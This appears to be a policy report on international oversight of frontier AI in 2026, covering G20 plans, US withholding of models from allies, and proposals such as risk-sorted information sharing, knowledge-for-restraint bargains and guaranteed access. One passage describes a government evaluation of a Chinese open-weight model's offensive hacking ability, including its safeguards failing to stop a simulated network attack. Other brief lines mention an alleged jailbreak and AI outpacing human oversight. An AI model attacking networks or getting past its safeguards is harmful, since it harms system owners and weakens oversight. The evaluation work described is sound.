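Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who backed the call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey and the president of the European Commission. Those five governments and the EU had accepted the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier. One can reconcile the two texts, because an institution can set standards without being a regulator, but these leaders evidently wanted more than the G20 had given them. They also asked that countries in every region get access to trusted evaluation, which would partly address the worry about dependence. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

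Trump then told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, and promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". Hours later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the same audience that Britain would be an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue this and to bring in other initiatives, including Norway's. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech.

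Britain and others have since made smaller agreements. In October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, with coordinated evaluations and a plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026)). Most other countries will not receive those reports. On 9 November, Finland and other governments joined researchers and leading AI companies in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026)). Three days later Britain and Norway issued a joint statement of intent covering defence, computing power and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

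On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the aim for the G20 was a "Manchester Compact", which leaders would agree at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the technology must serve the public good. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20's leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

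Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The British plan still lacks detail. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before the hearing. The organisers in Miami had planned no separate session on AI. Some British officials envisage two stages, starting with technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist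 it. Burnham conceded to MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

### Does withholding cause weak rules?

The president's ideology explains US participation in international AI rules much better than withholding does. The change from Biden to Trump is the best available test of this. The Biden administration launched the Political Declaration, signed the Council of Europe convention and hosted the institutes' first meeting, although it also divided allies into tiers for access to chips. The Trump administration opposed common rules even before the cut-off of June 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

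Secrecy better explains what the rules leave out. The frameworks from both presidencies exempt national security, exclude military uses or let states decide what to share. But governments would want these exemptions even if they fully trusted their allies, because Russia and China can also read a public report to an international body. Withholding between allies can therefore explain only part of the rules' weakness.

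Interest in regulation began to fade before allies lost access to models. In June 2025, Shamir and Khullar described a turn from safety to growth. By then the EU had withdrawn a proposed law on AI liability, and the British and American AI institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. Scott and Pan point to the EU's later proposal to delay parts of its AI Act as a sign that European and American views were converging. European governments wanted economic growth, and American withholding did not force them to soften their own law.

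Companies lobbied in the same direction. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the North Carolina meeting and supported light regulation. Huang advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave product safety to companies. Business Standard also reports that Washington has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that the largest American companies oppose. The companies do not oppose all common commitments, as the Paris pledge on testing shows, and they seem to object more to new regulators than to tests.

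Rivalry with China explains much of the American position, since the White House does not want rules that would let Chinese companies catch up. The rivalry also affects allies. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear that adversaries will not accept them. However, the rivalry can't explain why allies disclose so little to one another in groups that China has not joined.

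Several delegates at A Coruña also told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe, and doubts about the future of their alliance, had made some countries hesitant to sign. The summit took place in February, before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview or Washington restricted anyone's access to models. Distrust between allies can therefore weaken common rules even when nobody is withholding a model.

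Britain provides the strongest evidence that withholding itself has an effect. Former cabinet minister Darren Jones said Burnham should have signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, and attributed the refusal partly to AISI's special access to American models, which gave the government a reason to stay in step with Washington. A Politico article, translated by the Armenian site Mitk, quotes a person familiar with the government's thinking as saying it feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. Canada, Australia and Germany also depend on American models, but they had less to lose in privileged access, and their leaders signed.

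Two facts complicate this explanation. France did not sign the call either, although it had no access comparable to Britain's. Britain also endorsed the A Coruña text in February without the United States, so it does not always follow Washington. Still, two sources with different interests gave similar accounts of the British decision. The September restriction on AISI became public in the same week that Britain stayed out of the call, so aligning with Washington had not protected its access.

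Allies find it easier to agree on protecting technology than on testing it. In November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Britain was the only European signatory. Three signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also backed the Norwegian and Finnish call, so they evidently think they can protect technology and still submit it to tests.

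### When a country can run its own tests

Sovereign capability can also strengthen common rules. Tran argues that the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI, so both may come to need a third country that can audit systems and certify the results. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments to keep their options open, side with one power on some issues but not others, and propose standards that rival powers might both accept.

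This could help produce stronger rules, but the tactic of delay works against them. A middle power that benefits from standing between two camps may prefer vague commitments, since it could lose access to one side's chips or models by making a firm one. Tran's argument is therefore a better account of how such countries gain influence than of how the world gets enforceable rules.

Britain fits the optimistic version best. AP reports that the American institute has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, so Washington also has something to gain from British tests. AISI is drafting the standards for the G20, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. This help would let a government without its own institute judge a safety claim using evidence from neither the developer nor Washington. British officials have told AI companies that they expect full visibility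 of new models, and have threatened to legislate if they do not get it.

Britain has built the ability to test models but not a frontier model of its own. Having a domestic developer may even weaken a government's interest in strict rules, as France's promotion of Mistral at its February 2025 AI summit suggests. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

AISI can examine any open-weight model without asking permission, so it could already check compliance with a common rule for such models. To examine a closed model before release, it needs the developer's consent or a law compelling the developer to cooperate. Burnham has told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Britain has such a law, AISI can inspect closed models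 before release only if their developers agree, and Washington can ask them to refuse.

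## What could states agree while keeping secrets?

Allies could publish joint tests of other countries' models, warn each other about incidents and give notice before cutting off access, all without handing over a model's weights. Researchers have also proposed more ambitious bargains, in which the leading state shares knowledge in return for restraint or builds frontier models with its allies. Only the arrangements that require governments to reveal the least already exist in some form.

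### Sorting information by risk

Thurnherr designed a scheme for deciding what the British and American AI security institutes should share with the international network of such institutes. An official first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, improve other institutes' abilities or help them agree. If it would, the official asks whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could speed up other people's AI research or harm national security. The answers place the information in one of three categories.

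| Category | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Early safety research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with one trusted ally | Access to unreleased models, their test results, model weights, reports of break-ins at AI companies |

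In this scheme, test results for an unreleased model belong in the most restricted category and move to the middle one on the day the model goes on sale. Governments could therefore agree in advance when a secret expires. Officials who fear blame for releasing a file too early would then have a date to follow.

The clearest example of such sharing in 2026 concerned Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after its launch and before anyone could download its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a public test of writing working attacks on software flaws, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. It gained full control of the target in none of the test's 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.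 Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes cautioned that they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. They also cautioned that Kimi K3's overall score rested on a single benchmark.

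These results were for a released model, so they fall in Thurnherr's middle category, but they were easy to share. Neither institute risked losing the trust of a developer at home, and other testers could soon check the findings on their own computers. In the same month, UK AISI published tests of two other Chinese open-weight models. Unreleased American models were much harder to share. In September, Washington asked developers to keep them from AISI, then relented in October, so the most sensitive access went to one ally rather than the network, as Thurnherr had suggested it might.

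The scheme's main weakness is that the state with the information also answers the questions, so a government that wants a head start can always say that the risk is unclear. The categories are also broad, and Thurnherr notes that results on one subject may be far more sensitive than results on another. Sharing can even go too far, because if every institute adopts the same tests, they may all miss the same danger.

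Still, the leading states gain when institutes agree on how to test a model. American companies face fewer conflicting demands from abroad, and developers have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a larger bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state stops trying to build the most powerful kind of AI.

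In the model, each of two states decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and any new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and the two states race.

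Each side can punish the other by racing, so this deal needs no court or inspector to enforce it. Both also gain from keeping it. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives designs that already work.

Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery that only the leader has earns it 0.9 in every period, and a discovery that both have earns each of them 0.45. A leader who keeps one discovery back gains 0.45 a period. The model discounts value by 5 per cent for each period of delay, so that gain is worth about 9 in total. But the laggard then starts racing. If it won, the leader would miss a prize of 1 and lose a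 further 4 in every period, a loss worth about 100 from that point on. The leader will break the deal if the laggard is so far behind that the expected loss from it winning or causing accidents is less than 9.

With these values, a laggard only one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers to stop sharing. Both keep the deal only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wide gap always makes a race safer when states' abilities are public.

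The result depends on how much everyday AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard far behind the leader gives up and there is no race to prevent. If they are worth a great deal, the deal fails whatever the size of the gap.

Stafford and Trager also ask why the leader doesn't pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Payments work in some cases, but they let the gap grow, and once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race at the start, while it still has a chance. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Letting the laggard use the leader's AI over the internet, without learning how it works, is closer to a payment. If an ally relies on a subscription, its threat to build a rival may become less convincing each year.

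The two sides have to reveal enough to show that they are keeping the deal, but the model does not require perfect inspection. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. If the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, cheating isn't worthwhile, because research is expensive and an accident would expose it. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over a discovery on fixed dates. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because if the leader's research goes badly and the laggard catches up, the leader has nothing new to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

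The nearest real example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to an early American and Soviet draft that offered them too little. The final text therefore promised them help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of American alliances. But some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue a bomb. This risk is probably greater with AI, because the same chips and engineers can improve an ordinary model or work on a more dangerous one.

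The bargain suits close rivals better than it suits the United States and its allies. The United States has little reason to fear that France or South Korea will reach a breakthrough first, so it has little reason to offer them anything in return for restraint. It might still share methods for preventing accidents, because an accident in an allied country could also harm Americans.

### Building frontier models together

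Allies that may be too far behind to bargain alone might be able to bargain as a group. Belfield describes a possible joint project without the United States that would combine Dutch lithography and East Asian chip factories with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts it would happen, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, but thinks the possibility gives allies some leverage to negotiate better terms for joining an American-led project.

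The American-led version would be a partnership between governments and companies, like the Joint Strike Fighter programme that produced the F-35. It placed allies in three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received, whether their companies could bid for contracts and how early they got the aircraft. Belfield puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to that of the data centre needed for the largest training run thought possible by 2030.

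The partners would begin by ordering a future generation of chips together and training one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield considers giving every member a vote but thinks it more likely that the United States would decide and allies would have a right to be consulted. An unhappy ally could leave.

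To limit leaks, Belfield proposes keeping the computers in the United States and having American security agencies protect the buildings, networks and staff. Allies would supply money, chips and researchers, and could use the finished model. Each additional member would still raise the chance of a leak, mainly through the people it sent, though licensing copies of the weights abroad would add another risk. The US government would have to tell its partners when a training run would start and what data and how much computing power it would use. Belfield thinks a project could also share some of this information with adversaries to reassure them that no surprise was coming.

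Belfield uses seven criteria to compare the allied project with leaving frontier AI to companies or to the American government alone. The allied project ranks best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the low one for feasibility looks right in hindsight.

The case for sharing costs has weakened since Belfield made it in 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski report that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. American developers don't need allied governments' money for now. That could change, because these companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' confidence.

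Allies would also be paying for machines on American soil, and Washington could cut off their access, much as it removed Turkey from the F-35 program. They would therefore have to negotiate their rights before paying, as Britain tried to do with the F-35.

### Guaranteeing access

Within days, the June order led G7 governments to discuss guaranteed access for "trusted partners". The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that these partners could be countries or companies. President Macron argued that openness was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according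 to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. It did not include a trusted-partner scheme.

A government that wants to be a trusted partner needs to know how to qualify, but under the June executive order American agencies designate partners through an internal process. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls for published criteria and independent assessment. Adversaries would learn from the criteria which abilities concern Washington, but not how to build them.

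Woodward and Rogoyski propose assurances modelled on those governments already give each other about energy and arms supplies. A producer state would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off. Developers would build systems that could keep allied cyber agencies, hospitals and power companies connected while other users lost access. Such systems could have prevented the June order from cutting off every user.

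A promise of access also has to specify which version of a system the ally will get. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will move towards giving countries different versions of the same AI systems, with the strongest abilities reserved for some partners. An ally with a loosely worded guarantee could receive a weaker model and have no grounds for complaint. Access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its partnership with the United States.

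Few of these guarantees would survive a change of government, and some might not last that long. AISI lost its early access to American models and regained it within about six weeks under the same president. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as giving developers more latitude to cooperate with Britain, which permits access but does not guarantee it. Regulations also have a poor record. The Biden administration's top tier of preferred countries lasted only four months.

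A contract between a ministry and a developer would outlast an election, but the developer would still have to obey an export order, and the contract could at most compensate the ministry. A treaty backed by an act of Congress would be sturdier. The nuclear agreement between Britain and the United States has lasted since 1958, though the Americans have at times interrupted their sharing.

Even a short notice period would be valuable if the law protected it. The June order lasted 18 days, so with 30 days' notice no ally would have lost access. Washington would object that a dangerous model would stay available for a month after officials had found the danger, but it could address this by giving notice only to hospitals, public agencies and other users it had already vetted.

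A copy of the weights on the ally's own computers is the only guarantee that needs no further cooperation from Washington, but it also requires the United States to reveal the most. Open-weight models catch up so fast that a stored copy of a closed model would be better than a free download for only a few months.

The previous generation of a model is the most promising copy to share, because a leak would harm the owner less if competitors had caught up or soon would. The ally would gain more than one might expect from an older model, because a hospital that had built its software around an American model could keep that software running without rebuilding it. The ally would still have to pay for the processors to run the model.

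### Warnings, hotlines and shared definitions

Confidence-building measures are small, usually voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between states. During the Cold War they included hotlines between capitals, invitations to watch military exercises and rules for rival navies that met at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held to adapt the idea to AI. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of what models can and cannot do, marks that identify AI-made content, joint exercises and shared sets of test questions.

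Shoker and colleagues think governments can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research secret, because the two are separate lines of work. Thurnherr is less sure, because research that makes a system safer also makes it more reliable, and shared tests can help people who want to misuse a model. Governments could set up a hotline without running into either problem.

An incident warning would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach, and it would have needed to give only the date, the system entered and the weakness to repair. Thurnherr keeps reports of break-ins at the AI companies themselves in the most restricted category because their details could help someone steal model weights.

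On 9 October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said that American developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). These reports would help an ally only if American officials passed them on. Allies could ask to receive them within a set time, such as three days, when an incident affected systems on their territory.

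On 12 June, Washington could have used a hotline to warn allied governments a few hours before their ministries lost access to a model. But having a hotline doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Shoker and colleagues see an advantage in governments being able to change or drop measures like this easily, but an ally in a crisis may see that as their main flaw. Companies would also have to take part, because they usually know about an incident before any government does.

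Shared definitions are further along. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, ten governments agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they needed to protect. Combs quotes the American official behind it, Jacob Helberg: "Defining these foundations together lets us protect them together." The signatories also agreed to set up working groups on security, supply chains and the use of AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The declaration defines what the signatories should keep from outsiders, but no comparable text covers what they owe one another when something goes wrong.

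### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | What governments disclose | Who gains most | Does a version exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting information by risk | Standards and some test results | Institutes with little access of their own | Partly, in joint tests such as that of Kimi K3 |
| Knowledge for restraint | Older discoveries, and signs that each side is keeping the deal | The leader, if a rival is close behind | Not for AI; the nuclear treaty is the nearest example |
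| Allied partnership | The finished model's use, and plans for training it | Allies without a frontier developer, if their rights are secure | Not for frontier AI; the F-35 is the model |
| Guaranteed access | Grounds for a cut-off, and the weights if the ally holds a copy | Dependent states | Only as informal and revocable access |
| Confidence-building measures | Basic facts about incidents, and agreed terms | States that foreign models may harm by accident | Partly, in voluntary pledges and shared definitions |

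Guaranteed access would depend on the shared definitions. Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, and unless the agreement defined them, an alleged jailbreak like the one reported in June would be enough to suspend the guarantee. Governments could negotiate that definition now without showing each other their models.
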